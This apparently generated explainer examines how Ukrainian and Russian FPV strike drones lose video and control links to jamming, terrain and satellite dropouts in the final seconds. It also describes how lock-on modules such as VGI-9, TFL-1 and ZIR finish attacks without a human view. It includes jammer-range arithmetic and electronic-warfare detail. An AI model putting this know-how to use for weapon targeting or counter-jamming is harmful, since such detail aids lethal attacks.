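# Autonomous terminal guidance under jamming in Ukraine and the loss of the operator's final look

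## What does a drone crew see before impact?

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot flies by watching video from a camera in its nose. In the Russia–Ukraine war, both armies load these drones with explosives and fly them into soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, which destroys the drones. Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

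The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers it by radio until it hits something. Jamming, which means transmitting radio noise strong enough to drown out a signal, often cuts this link shortly before impact. Both armies have responded with lock-on, in which the pilot marks an object in the picture and the drone's own computer tracks it and steers into it. Jamming then no longer reliably saves the target, but it can still cut off the crew's view, and the drone may strike whether or not anyone is watching.

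### From the first sighting to the launch

The fullest first-hand account of such a strike is in Jajcay's *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. He kept count, but his numbers cover only radio-controlled drones flown by one team in one sector.

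The two most important members of an FPV crew are the pilot and the navigator. The pilot wears virtual-reality goggles that show the picture from the drone's forward-facing camera. The navigator gives spoken directions, usually while watching video from both the FPV drone and the reconnaissance drones that are following the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the same pair working close to the front line. Crews of larger aircraft can have more people. In Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone*, a longer-range strike drone crew has a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a sapper, a soldier trained to handle explosives. FPV teams also need someone to do the technician's work. About a quarter of the drones that reached Jajcay's team had a fault that kept them on the ground, and the crew usually found it only while preparing to launch.

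Reconnaissance drones usually find the target for the crew. Most often these are DJI Mavics, which are Chinese consumer quadcopters, or larger winged aircraft flown from further back. *How drone combat in Ukraine is changing face of warfare*, a March 2024 Reuters graphic feature by Zafra, Hunder and colleagues, describes the steps that follow. It draws on an analysis of more than 50 videos of drone attacks and interviews with over a dozen manufacturers, soldiers and officials. The reconnaissance pilot spots a possible target and sends its coordinates to commanders through a secure messenger. The coordinates go into Kropyva, a digital map of Russian targets. A commander then chooses between artillery, which delivers a bigger explosion, and a drone, which is better at hitting a moving target.

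By 2026 some of this had become faster. ArmyInform's *50 kilometers under surveillance* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, follows a reconnaissance crew whose analyst, call sign Nox, watches the camera in real time and enters every movement, vehicle and soldier into Delta, the army's shared digital map. Strike crews see the entries there and, he says, "they engage these targets". He doesn't mention a commander, perhaps only because he was describing the process briefly in an interview. CSIS adds that a streaming service inside Delta lets several people watch one reconnaissance feed together and log what they find.

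Several people may have looked at a target before the FPV pilot does, but they saw it earlier. In Jajcay's team, about 15 minutes passed between the request for a strike and the impact in the best conditions. On a crowded part of the front, where a dozen teams might compete for a handful of radio frequencies, a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one before taking off. If a reconnaissance drone stays over the target all that time, the navigator can follow any changes, but if it has to leave, the crew must rely on what was seen earlier.

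### What the pilot's picture shows

Once the drone is airborne, the pilot has little besides the picture and the navigator's voice. To save money, the drones Jajcay flew had no compass, no satellite-navigation receiver and no inertial navigation (sensors that work out position from the drone's own movement). They were built to be agile, which makes them unstable, and he writes that they cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger above a target. That is a little too strong as a general rule, because The War Zone's *Ukrainian FPV Drones Hunt, Kill Russian Armor Inside Building* describes footage of an FPV drone hovering inside a warehouse before it hits an armoured vehicle. A good pilot with a good drone can evidently hover briefly, but an FPV crew can't routinely stop in the air and look at something until they are sure what it is, as a Mavic crew does.

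The picture is poor. Most of these drones send low-resolution analogue video, an older technology that CSIS says is still used because it is cheap and reliable. Makers of lock-on equipment compensate with magnification. One widely used system, the VGI-9, puts an enlarged view in a corner of the pilot's screen so that he can identify the target more precisely. Few of the drones in Jajcay's account could see in the dark, and winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours. The cameras also can't see through walls, so a pilot who aims at the entrance to a basement can't see who is inside.

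Signal delay may also make the pilot's view out of date. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds among the strains on FPV pilots. With a delay that long, a car driving at 60 km/h is 33 to 50 metres further along the road than it appears to the pilot. It would be hard to fly an unstable racing drone by hand through a doorway under those conditions, so the figure probably describes bad connections rather than typical ones. Even a fraction of that delay would matter if someone stepped out from behind a parked car.

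The object in the picture may also be a decoy. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and CSIS reports that these confuse human operators as well as recognition software. Jajcay counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the target, the crew identified it correctly, the drone struck it and the charge went off. By that standard, 43 percent of sorties succeeded.

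The videos that have made these drones famous are good evidence of what a pilot can see on a good day, but rather weak evidence of what pilots normally see. *The FPV Drone Footage From Ukraine Is Unprecedented* (2026), an article on the photography news site PetaPixel, describes clips in which one can see the whites of a soldier's eyes. In The Times' *Inside Ukraine’s deadly drone war*, by contrast, the last second of a Russian soldier in a foxhole is a grainy image that then fizzles out. Both descriptions can be accurate, but units choose which clips to post on the messaging service Telegram, and they have little reason to post the ones that show mostly static. Jajcay calls the spectacular strikes that people know from social media rare exceptions.

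Unlike dropping a bomb, a hand-flown attack has no single moment of release. As long as the pilot has a picture and the drone obeys, he can in principle turn away, until the drone is too close and too fast for a turn to make a difference. In practice many pilots commit sooner, because the radio connection tends to fail as the drone nears the ground. Jajcay describes crews climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia carries it there after they lose control. The pilot then makes his last real decision at the top of the dive, with the target still some way off. On a drone with lock-on, the pilot commits, or at least hands over control, when he confirms the target by eye and flips the switch, though with a working connection he can still make small corrections.

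A drone's camera shows more detail as it nears the target, but the connection gets worse as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to be looking at static in the final seconds, when he could otherwise best tell a rifle from a walking stick.

### Two links, and two ways to lose them

"The signal" consists of two links. The control link carries the pilot's commands up to the drone, and the video link carries the camera picture back down. They use separate equipment on board, and either piece can fail by itself. The faults Jajcay's team found most often before launch were in the receiver that takes in the commands or the transmitter that sends the video. The links also use different frequencies, so when a drone is jammed, the pilot loses either control or the picture, depending on which frequency is disrupted, according to Reuters.

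If the pilot loses the video feed, the drone may still obey him, but he cannot see what he is steering towards. An engineer quoted in GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* says Russian jamming crews try to blind the pilot in this way, by filling his goggles with "snow", rather than take over the drone. Analogue video suits them because it is easy to detect and overpower. The pilot could still throw the drone off course, but he would not know whether there was any reason to.

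A drone's video can also continue after its control signal is lost. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that the Russian side intercepted from a Ukrainian drone with lock-on. The drone lost its control signal but continued its attack and kept transmitting video. Because the Russians recorded the feed, it does not prove that the Ukrainian crew was receiving the same picture. If they were, they could watch the attack but no longer control the drone.

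Often both links degrade instead of failing outright. In the warehouse attack, about three miles from the front line, both links held as the drones went down inside the building, but with significant degradation. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, an article on early Ukrainian drones with some automatic steering, notes that FPV feeds often turn patchy or cut out just before impact. A crew may therefore see half a second of picture, then noise, then another half second of picture, and have to decide based on that.

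Fibre-optic drones are the exception because radio jamming does not affect the thin cable they trail, which carries both commands and video. If the cable snaps, the crew loses both at once.

### The final look

The final look is the view of the target and its surroundings that a person has just before impact, while that person can still stop the attack. It requires both the video link and the control link. A pilot who loses video may still be able to stop the drone but can't see whether to do so. If commands no longer reach the drone, the pilot may see a child run into the frame but be unable to stop the attack.

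The reconnaissance drone overhead may still send a clear picture after the FPV drone's video has cut out, so the navigator can still see the target. But the crew cannot stop the strike unless someone can also turn the FPV drone away.

The length of the final look varies a great deal. In August 2026 Bellini's *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, for the American broadcaster Scripps News, reconstructed a Russian FPV attack near Kramatorsk, in eastern Ukraine. It found that the pilot had 15 seconds in which he could make out his target, an unarmed young civilian on a bicycle, and struck anyway. A crew can waste the opportunity that the final look gives it, or refuse it. A former Ukrainian Mavic pilot in The Kyiv Independent's *You try not to look at the face* had a rule never to look at a soldier's face before dropping a munition, because the face might stay with him. Even if a crew may misuse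 the final look, losing it still matters, and some things are visible only in that last view.

The crew may see a passer-by on a road that was empty when the request went out 15 minutes earlier. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers almost four kilometres in that time, and no reconnaissance picture taken before the launch could include someone who was then in the next village.

The pilot's final look may also reveal that the reconnaissance crew has misjudged a vehicle. From high above, the crew sees little more than a van's roof and outline. An FPV drone approaches low and fast from the side or front, and its pilot may see markings, cargo or people next to the van for the first time. Such a mistake is easy to imagine with some of the targets that crews attack. In one of the two videos that The War Zone examined, the target, described as an enemy car, is parked by a road in a town or village.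 Its outline probably didn't show that it belonged to the enemy.

Surrender is the clearest case of what an earlier picture can miss, because the drone itself prompts it. The soldier in The Times' account stood up and grabbed his rifle when he heard the drone. In the clips PetaPixel describes, some soldiers shoot at the drone and others lie on the ground with their hands clasped in prayer. It is hard to judge whether clasped hands amount to surrender, but a crew with only a picture from fifteen minutes earlier could not even consider the question. Sometimes there is also no human enemy nearby to surrender to. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield and met Ukrainian soldiers only when he surrendered.

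Jajcay's records suggest that such changes are plausible. The vast majority of his team's sorties went against targets that another weapon, most often a mortar or a munition from a reusable drone, had already hit. His complaint is about waste, but people at a place struck a few minutes ago may also be wounded, trying to surrender or coming to help, and any earlier picture of it is almost certainly out of date.

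In an ordinary strike, the pilot is the last person who can notice that something is wrong, and he has only a poor picture and a few seconds. With lock-on, the drone can continue its attack after losing its video and control links, when nobody can see the target or call the drone off. The law of war still obliges the attacker to take precautions to spare civilians, which leaves open who checks for them just before impact when the crew can't.

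## Why does the picture fail in the last seconds?

A radio-controlled drone flies away from its pilot at some height for most of its route, then descends, usually next to enemy soldiers and their equipment. There it is close to enemy jammers and low enough for hills, buildings or the curve of the earth to block its signals. Crews therefore lose the connection most often near the target, although they can also lose it elsewhere and without any jamming.

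### A jammer beside the target

Russian units place jammers on or beside the things they want to protect. CSIS describes portable equipment that jams signals within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable asset, disrupting drones during their final approach. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that such jammers, once reserved for armies' most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches. Unmanned Airspace quotes the Royal United Services Institute in London as calling short-range jammers "now ubiquitous" on Russian vehicles and fighting positions.

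A nearby jammer overpowers a distant pilot's signal because radio signals weaken quickly with distance. Their power spreads over a larger area, so a signal is a quarter as strong at twice the distance and a hundredth as strong at ten times the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the drone, which Jajcay gives as the upper end for FPV pilots, and the jammer is 250 metres from it, or 40 times closer. If the two transmit with equal power on the same frequency, the noise reaches the drone 1,600 times stronger than the pilot's commands. At 50 metres it is 40,000 times stronger. Real jammers lose some of this advantage because they have to spread their power over many frequencies, and a pilot can use a better antenna. But the margin is so large that a jammer one soldier can carry may be enough.

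The connection usually gets worse over some distance before it fails. The VGI-9 lock-on system shows the signal-to-noise ratio on the pilot's screen, and CSIS writes that a value near or below zero means heavy disruption. (On the logarithmic scale normally used for this ratio, zero means the noise is as strong as the signal.) A pilot who watches the number gets some warning that the drone is entering a jamming bubble.

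This explanation works best for the control link, because the drone receives the commands, while the crew receives the video. A jammer on the target is about as far from the crew as the drone is, so being close to the drone gives it no advantage in blocking the video. To spoil the picture, it has to transmit more powerfully than the drone or have a clearer path to the crew's antenna. A small jammer on a vehicle is therefore a good explanation for a drone that stops obeying commands, but a weaker one for a pilot who sees only static. This fits what engineers told GIS Reports about Russian video jammers, which scan a broad range of frequencies from elevated positions well behind the front. Published accounts tend to describe "losing the signal" without identifying which link failed.

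A jamming radius of 200 to 300 metres covers 13 to 28 hectares, so a jammer on a truck parked in a village also blocks commands to any drone above the neighbouring houses.

### Jamming along the rest of the route

A small jammer is strong at close range because its signal weakens quickly with distance, but this also means that extending its reach from 250 metres to 2.5 km takes a hundred times the power, if nothing else changes. Russia's long-range jamming depends on large generators and specialised equipment, according to CSIS, and can disrupt drones over much larger areas. Ukrainian long-range drones flying into Russia have to cross a strip of such systems about 60 km wide along the border.

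Long-range jamming can cut a drone's connection to its pilot minutes before it nears its target, but crews have found ways to work around this. The VGI-9 has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction when the connection fails, so the drone flies on through the jammed area and the pilot takes over again on the far side. This doesn't help if the target is inside the jammed area. As a drone flies towards a Russian position, it also generally gets closer to Russian jammers and further from its pilot, so even jamming that covers a whole sector should do the most harm towards the end of the flight.

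Jajcay writes that when the Russians switched on their jammers, their own drones could not fly either. Even so, he found FPV operations effectively impossible whenever the enemy had jammers available and running.

Ukrainian jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, whom CSIS identifies as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that friendly jamming frequently interferes with them. Jajcay's team usually received a warning and kept its drones on the ground, sometimes for several hours. When the warning didn't come, the drones crashed. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers also often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. Most of this jamming probably happens over Ukrainian positions, early in the flight, so it explains lost drones better than it explains pictures lost just before impact. Where the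 two armies' trenches are close together, though, a Ukrainian jammer could also reach a drone over a Russian target.

Drones can even disrupt each other. In Jajcay's account, two of them on the same channel usually meant a crash.

### Hills, buildings and the horizon

A drone near the ground can lose its connection even when no one is jamming it. Its radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the pilot's antenna needs a mostly clear path to the drone. CSIS lists the radio horizon, the limit beyond which terrain or the earth itself blocks the signal, as a separate cause of failed missions.

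Over flat ground, radio engineers estimate this limit with a simple rule. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres:

d ≈ 4.1 × √h

The rule comes from geometry. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. For the earth, that is 3.6 km times the square root of the height in metres. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further than light. Engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises the factor to 4.1. If both antennas are above the ground, the maximum range between them is the sum of their horizon distances.

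If the pilot's antenna is at ground level, a drone 20 km away drops below the horizon at a height of about 24 metres, or (20 ÷ 4.1)², and the pilot loses it. That is the height of an eight-storey building. At 10 km the limit is only about 6 metres. Raising the antenna onto a 10-metre mast lets the drone 20 km away descend to about 3 metres.

These figures are for bare, flat ground, and real ground is usually worse. If a pilot at ground level is 5 km from a building 15 metres high, a drone attacking a vehicle 100 metres behind that building drops out of line of sight just above roof height. Radio waves bend somewhat around edges, so the picture may break up first and disappear a moment later. In a town, a tree line or a row of houses normally matters much more than the curve of the earth.

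Jajcay considered the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle to using these drones. His team could not attack some targets because they were behind a hill or a tall building. When crews put the drone into a dive and relied on inertia for the last stretch, they lost a lot of precision against targets as small as a window or a basement entrance.

### A dive that loses the satellite

The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, shows that a crew can lose its picture with no enemy action and no hill in the way. Ukrainian units use it far beyond the range of ordinary FPV drones. Euromaidan Press reports that a National Guard corps patrols occupied roads up to 160 km behind the front with Hornets and similar aircraft. By the horizon rule, a drone at that distance would have to stay above about 1,500 metres to keep a direct link to a ground antenna. The Hornet instead connects to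 its operator through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, now analyses lessons from combat for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he told Business Insider in August 2026 that steep dives and aggressive manoeuvres sometimes break the connection because the antenna loses the satellite. *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, published by El HuffPost, the Spanish edition of HuffPost, gives the same account. This probably happens because an antenna that faces the sky in level flight faces the horizon when the drone points its nose at the ground.

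A strike drone dives when it attacks, so this fault appears just when the crew may want a final look. If commands and video both go through the Starlink terminal, as UNIAN's description suggests, the crew loses both together. Zhluktenko did not say how often this happens, but he said more generally that Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact, and he blamed the design of many drones as well as Russian jamming. Unlike signal loss behind a hill, the Hornet's problem is partly a design choice, and another antenna or a shallower dive might ease it.

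SpaceX also sets limits on Starlink. Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026), from a Ukrainian defence news site, reports that speed restrictions within Ukraine are hampering jet-powered drones that intercept other drones. The report concerns aerial combat, but a strike drone diving faster than the limit could presumably run into the same restriction.

### Changing frequencies, and why the jammers followed

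A jammer blocks only the frequencies it transmits on. If a drone stays on one channel, the jammer can put all its power there. Skydio, an American manufacturer, learned this in 2022, when its fixed-frequency X2 drones struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. If a drone can jump between ten channels, the jammer has to find the right one quickly or cover all ten with a tenth of its power in each. By the square rule, spreading the power this way shrinks a bubble of 250 metres to about 80.

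For commands this has worked fairly well. GIS Reports, whose team visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, found that Ukrainian control links now show jamming in real time and switch channels automatically, and that some use several receivers. Russia responded mostly by transmitting noise across wide bands, which had not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet. Jajcay's account is much less favorable, but he served earlier and flew cheap drones on which frequency hopping was still rare. The workshop's engineers build and adapt their own equipment for an elite unit, so both accounts may be accurate for the drones they describe.

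Video is harder to protect than the control signal. A moving picture contains far more information than the movements of a control stick, so it takes up more of the radio spectrum. Analogue video also needs a fairly strong transmitter, and jammers can therefore find and overpower it easily. Ukrainian crews have moved their video to bands that ordinary commercial equipment does not use, or have hidden it among other traffic. Some have switched to digital video, which gives a clearer and more resilient picture but costs more and adds delay. According to GIS Reports, the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide whether a frontline attack succeeds. Most frontline FPV drones remain analogue for that reason, so the most widely used drones still have the most vulnerable picture.

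Crews have also tried to shorten or raise the signal's path. A relay, or repeater, is a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the attacking drone and passes the signal on. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cites a Russian military blogger who observed that Ukraine widely uses heavy multicopters that both carry smaller drones and serve as repeaters. A relay gets around hills and the horizon, but CSIS cautions that crews cannot always get one or rely on it. A receiver high in the air is also exposed to more enemy transmitters.

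Russia has done something similar with its long-range drones. Its first attempts to put communication links on them, in early 2025, were unreliable and easy to jam, according to Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces (Ukrainska Pravda, *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear*, 2026). He says that around September 2025 Russian forces began actively testing Starlink and mesh networks, in which the control signal hops from drone to drone, and that they used the mesh technique to attack a passenger train in Zhytomyr, about 140 km from Kyiv. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes the view from a long-range Russian drone over a city, with roads, apartment blocks and parks appearing as the weapon closes in. These links can give crews a view that they had lost or never had, and some have used it to hit civilian targets more accurately.

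Satellite links avoid most trench jammers, but they can be jammed too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026) describes a Russian system, the Volna Kupol Garant, that can suppress Starlink over 20 square kilometres, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry. That is about a hundred times the area a trench jammer covers. Euromaidan Press' *Third one down* puts the price at about $1.8 million per unit, the reported price of 150 to 360 Hornet drones. Spending that much makes sense only because so many Ukrainian drones depend on Starlink, and any link that works well enough for everyone to adopt becomes worth building a jammer for.

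Starlink jammers are easier to locate than small jammers because drowning out a satellite signal takes a lot of power. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces destroyed the first one on 14 June 2026 and that open-source researchers had recorded a third loss by August. Euromaidan Press is a Ukrainian outlet with little reason to play down such successes, but if the losses are roughly as reported, a Hornet crew in 2026 may be more likely to lose the picture because of its own drone's dive than because of a Starlink jammer.

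### How often does the crew lose the picture?

No published source seems to measure how often the picture fails in the last seconds. Zhluktenko's "often" is an experienced operator's impression. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but CSIS attributes this partly to pilot error and moving targets and doesn't say how many failures come from each cause. The closest thing to a measurement is the record Jajcay kept for his team.

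| Outcome of a sortie (Jajcay's team, 2024–25) | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Failed because of unannounced friendly jamming | about 3% |
| Failed because of interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | up to about 10% |

Enemy jamming was by far the largest cause of failure, at 31 percent, but that figure is a poor measure of how often the crew loses the picture just before impact, because it covers the whole flight and does not separate the control link from the video link. It may be too high for a normal crew, because Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jammers were almost certainly running in the target area. It also leaves out the sorties that the team refused to fly. Counting those lowers the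 team's success rate from 43 percent to between 20 and 30, which means that the team declined between 30 and 53 percent of requests because of weather, technical faults or interference.

The count also leaves out every drone that lost its picture and hit the target anyway. A crew that saw static for the last 50 metres and then heard from a reconnaissance pilot that the target was burning would have recorded a success. The hits in the table therefore probably include an unknown number made without a picture at the end.

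The armies evidently consider the problem serious. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* traces the growing interest in drones that can lock on to a target back to at least mid-2023, and explains that Ukraine wanted them because its drones were losing the operator's signal before they reached their targets. Lock-on will make the loss of the picture even harder to count. A jammed link often makes an ordinary drone miss, and someone records the miss, but a drone with lock-on can lose its link, still hit the target and be recorded as a success.

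## How does a locked-on drone finish an attack by itself?

The module that adds lock-on to an FPV drone is usually smaller than a bar of soap. It holds a computer, its software and sometimes a camera. The Fourth Law, a company based in Kyiv, told CSIS that its version, the TFL-1, costs about $50 to $100.

The module takes its picture directly from the onboard camera, while the pilot gets a copy by radio. Jamming can therefore fill the pilot's goggles with static without affecting the picture the software uses, so the drone may still have a usable picture of the target in the seconds when the crew sees nothing.

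### From the search to the impact

An attack with lock-on starts like any other FPV attack, with the pilot flying by hand until the target comes into view. The VGI-9 also requires a PIN code before the mission to activate the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. During the search, the pilot can still look at another object, come round again or call off the attack. If the connection fails before the search ends, the automatic stage may never begin, according to Euromaidan Press.

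Next the pilot marks the target, which can happen quickly. In the video that the Russian side intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, several signal-loss warnings appeared early in the flight. At 56 seconds, a menu appeared with a message that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the word on the screen changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot may have been watching the target before the menu appeared, so he may have considered it for longer than six seconds. But a pilot who has seen the signal drop out several times has good reason to lock on early, while he still can.

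With the TFL-1, the pilot flips a single switch, and a red square appears around the target. This is the last point at which he can simply choose a different target. If the square is around the wrong object, he has to notice the mistake on a small, grainy picture that may be about to disappear.

From then on, the software has to find the same object again in every new picture. This is easier with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, because a truck crossing the view at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between pictures, and the tracker can search close to its last position. The harder part is that the truck's appearance changes as it turns and as the drone gets closer. The Fourth Law uses a separate neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to redraw the target's outline as it moves.

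In outline, a second algorithm steers the drone to keep the target in the middle of the picture, correcting for wind and the target's movement until the drone hits. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons, cites the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, on drones that intercept other drones. He said that detection and tracking are not the hardest part, and that control gets harder as speeds rise.

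How much a person can change at this stage depends on the system and the link. A VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections to aim for the thinnest armour on a tank, but without a link he cannot change anything.

The drone's solo flight can last from a few seconds to more than a minute. The Fourth Law's own FPV drone, the Lupynis-10, flies at up to 80 km/h, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. At that speed it covers 500 metres to a parked vehicle in about 23 seconds. If the vehicle is driving towards the drone at 50 km/h, they meet after 14 seconds. If it is driving away at 50 km/h, the drone closes at only 30 km/h and needs a minute to reach it. In that time the vehicle travels more than 800 metres, far enough to get from an open road into the middle of a village.

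Makers have been increasing the range at which a drone can lock on. Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could at first lock on from 400 metres and by summer 2025 from 2,000 metres, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The published range for the TFL-1 rose from 400 or 500 metres in 2025 to 1,000 metres in July 2026, when DroneXL (2026) described the newest drone that carries it. A longer range lets the pilot lock on well outside a trench jammer's bubble of 200 to 300 metres, but it also means he makes his last decision further from the impact, when the target is smaller in the picture.

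### What VGI-9, TFL-1 and ZIR do differently

Most public descriptions of these systems come from their makers, often through interviews with CSIS, and no independent body seems to have published tests of them. The table gives the makers' figures where there are any.

| | VGI-9 | TFL-1 | ZIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the target | The pilot, by eye, in an enlarged view | The pilot, by eye, in an enlarged view | The software detects objects of the types it has learned |
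| Distance at lock-on | No published figure in CSIS's account | 400–500 m in 2025, up to 1,000 m in 2026 | 1 km |
| Fastest target | 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 64 km/h |
| If jamming begins before lock-on | Cruise control holds altitude, speed and direction | Cruise mode continues along the same path until control returns | The maker says the system works by itself for up to 3 km |
| What the pilot can still change after lock-on | Small corrections, while the link lasts | Nothing that the maker describes | Nothing that the maker describes |

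The speeds are probably best cases. A drone that flies at 80 km/h can hit a vehicle doing 80 km/h from the front or the side, but it cannot catch one from behind. A soldier who took part in trials of the TFL-1 said it could track a moving target from 400 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises a report in Le Monde.

ZIR, from ZIR System, stands apart because its software automatically detects targets and locks on to them, according to CSIS. It can identify targets including infantry, civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as tanks, artillery and air-defence systems. CSIS doesn't explain when a ZIR pilot approves a target, though it says elsewhere that humans still make engagement decisions in Ukraine's forces. The company wants to build a drone that flies to a zone, finds a target there and attacks it without any communication.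 Deciding when such a system has gone from helping the pilot to choosing for him is a legal and policy question as well as an engineering one.

### Holding a course, following an image, recognising a type

Companies and journalists use the word "AI" for at least three functions that work quite differently, and a drone may have any combination of them.

Cruise mode only holds a course and doesn't track the target, which may not be in view. A two-degree heading error puts the drone 35 metres to one side after a kilometre, which the pilot can correct if the picture returns. The company's announcement of the TFL-1 lists cruise flight and the final approach as separate abilities (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*). The public accounts don't describe what happens if the pilot never regains control. Presumably the armed drone flies on until it hits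 something or its battery runs out, endangering anyone who lives along its path.

Tracking software follows the appearance of whatever the pilot marked, so it can track a building or a car without identifying whether it is military. During a test of Underdog in western Ukraine, the pilot turned the drone until its camera showed the van he was sitting in, and the system briefly offered to lock on to it before he steered away. The software had no information identifying the car he was supposed to chase, rather than the van, as the intended target.

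The tracker follows whatever the pilot locked it onto, so the attack depends on the pilot having identified the target correctly. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex recalls a strike 20 km away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and says he could not have hit it without the additional guidance. The guidance would have worked equally well on a decoy. A tracker can also lose its target or jump to another object. The Institute for the Study of War mentions reported glitches in the autonomous lock-on of Russia's Lancet-3 drones.

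Recognition software compares shapes in the picture with types of object it has learned from examples. It can miss a real tank or label something else a tank. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, even though the training footage included Russian tanks in fields (Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). In the same article, a developer at the German company Lancelot Systems says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. That percentage appears to be the software's own score for each vehicle, which can be high even when the identification is wrong.

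Russian units have also painted zebra-like stripes on vehicles to confuse recognition software, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its longer-range drones use shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. The software on these drones recognises a target and then places the tracking marker itself, so a recognition error can start an attack, whereas a mistaken attack by a TFL-1 drone would have to start with an error by the pilot.

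Recognition doesn't have to lead to an attack, however. The Fourth Law sells another module, for drones that hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones, that outlines a detected Shahed in green and leaves all the steering to the pilot. In 2024, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* described footage of a Ukrainian test in which recognition and tracking were also separate steps. The software outlined people in green, and when the operator aimed at one of them and switched on tracking, that person's outline turned red. Militarnyi guessed that the software found the people automatically and that a person chose which one to lock on to.

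Functions also overlap within one product. According to Velhan's summary, the TFL-1 has ordinary AI targeting and a mode with an enhanced neural network for armoured targets. This mode should help it stay on a tank that is driving past other vehicles. Velhan also quotes an engineer from a Ukrainian unit that had bought 100 of the modules, who said reliable AI guidance was extremely difficult to achieve, especially when it had to recognise soldiers on foot confidently without advanced optics.

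None of these functions determines whether an attack on the object would be lawful. The class "minivan" includes both vans carrying ammunition and vans carrying children. Soldiers use civilian cars, so recognising a car as civilian does not establish that it is protected, and a truck recognised as military may be carrying wounded people. The pilot has to judge whether the attack would be lawful before he flips the switch, from the picture and what the reconnaissance crew has told him.

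### Can the pilot call it off?

CSIS writes of Ukrainian forces in general that current practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but its detailed accounts of VGI-9, TFL-1 and ZIR describe no command that cancels an attack after lock-on. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes none either in its long article on The Fourth Law, which draws heavily on the company's own statements. Such a command may still exist, because the accounts mostly cover what the products add to a strike, and a pilot who hands over control with a switch can perhaps take it back with the same switch. Velhan lists a manual mode among the TFL-1's three modes but doesn't say whether the pilot can return to it during the dive.

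The VGI-9's small corrections are the closest thing to an abort that CSIS describes for any of the three. They are meant to improve a hit, for example by moving the drone towards a better part of a tank, and may be too small to steer it away from a house.

The best public evidence that a pilot can break off a locked attack comes from a test of NORDA's Underdog watched by a New York Times reporter. The test pilot, a Polish volunteer called Janusz, chased a black SUV with an unarmed drone. He placed a cursor over the car, selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived from about 215 feet (66 metres) and within seconds was almost at the windscreen, where Janusz took over again and banked away. He then locked on from more than 500 feet (150 metres) and again overrode the software at the last moment. This time the drone passed so close that the radio in the car picked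 up the whine of its motors.

The test shows that a pilot can take back control very late in a dive, at least with this system. The reporter points out that the conditions were easy. The drone flew in daylight with a constant line of sight to a single slow car, with no branches or power lines in the way. Janusz also knew beforehand that he would have to turn away. A pilot in combat expects to hit, and would first have to notice a child beside the target, understand what he was seeing and decide to stop, while the drone travelled 22 metres every second at 80 km/h.

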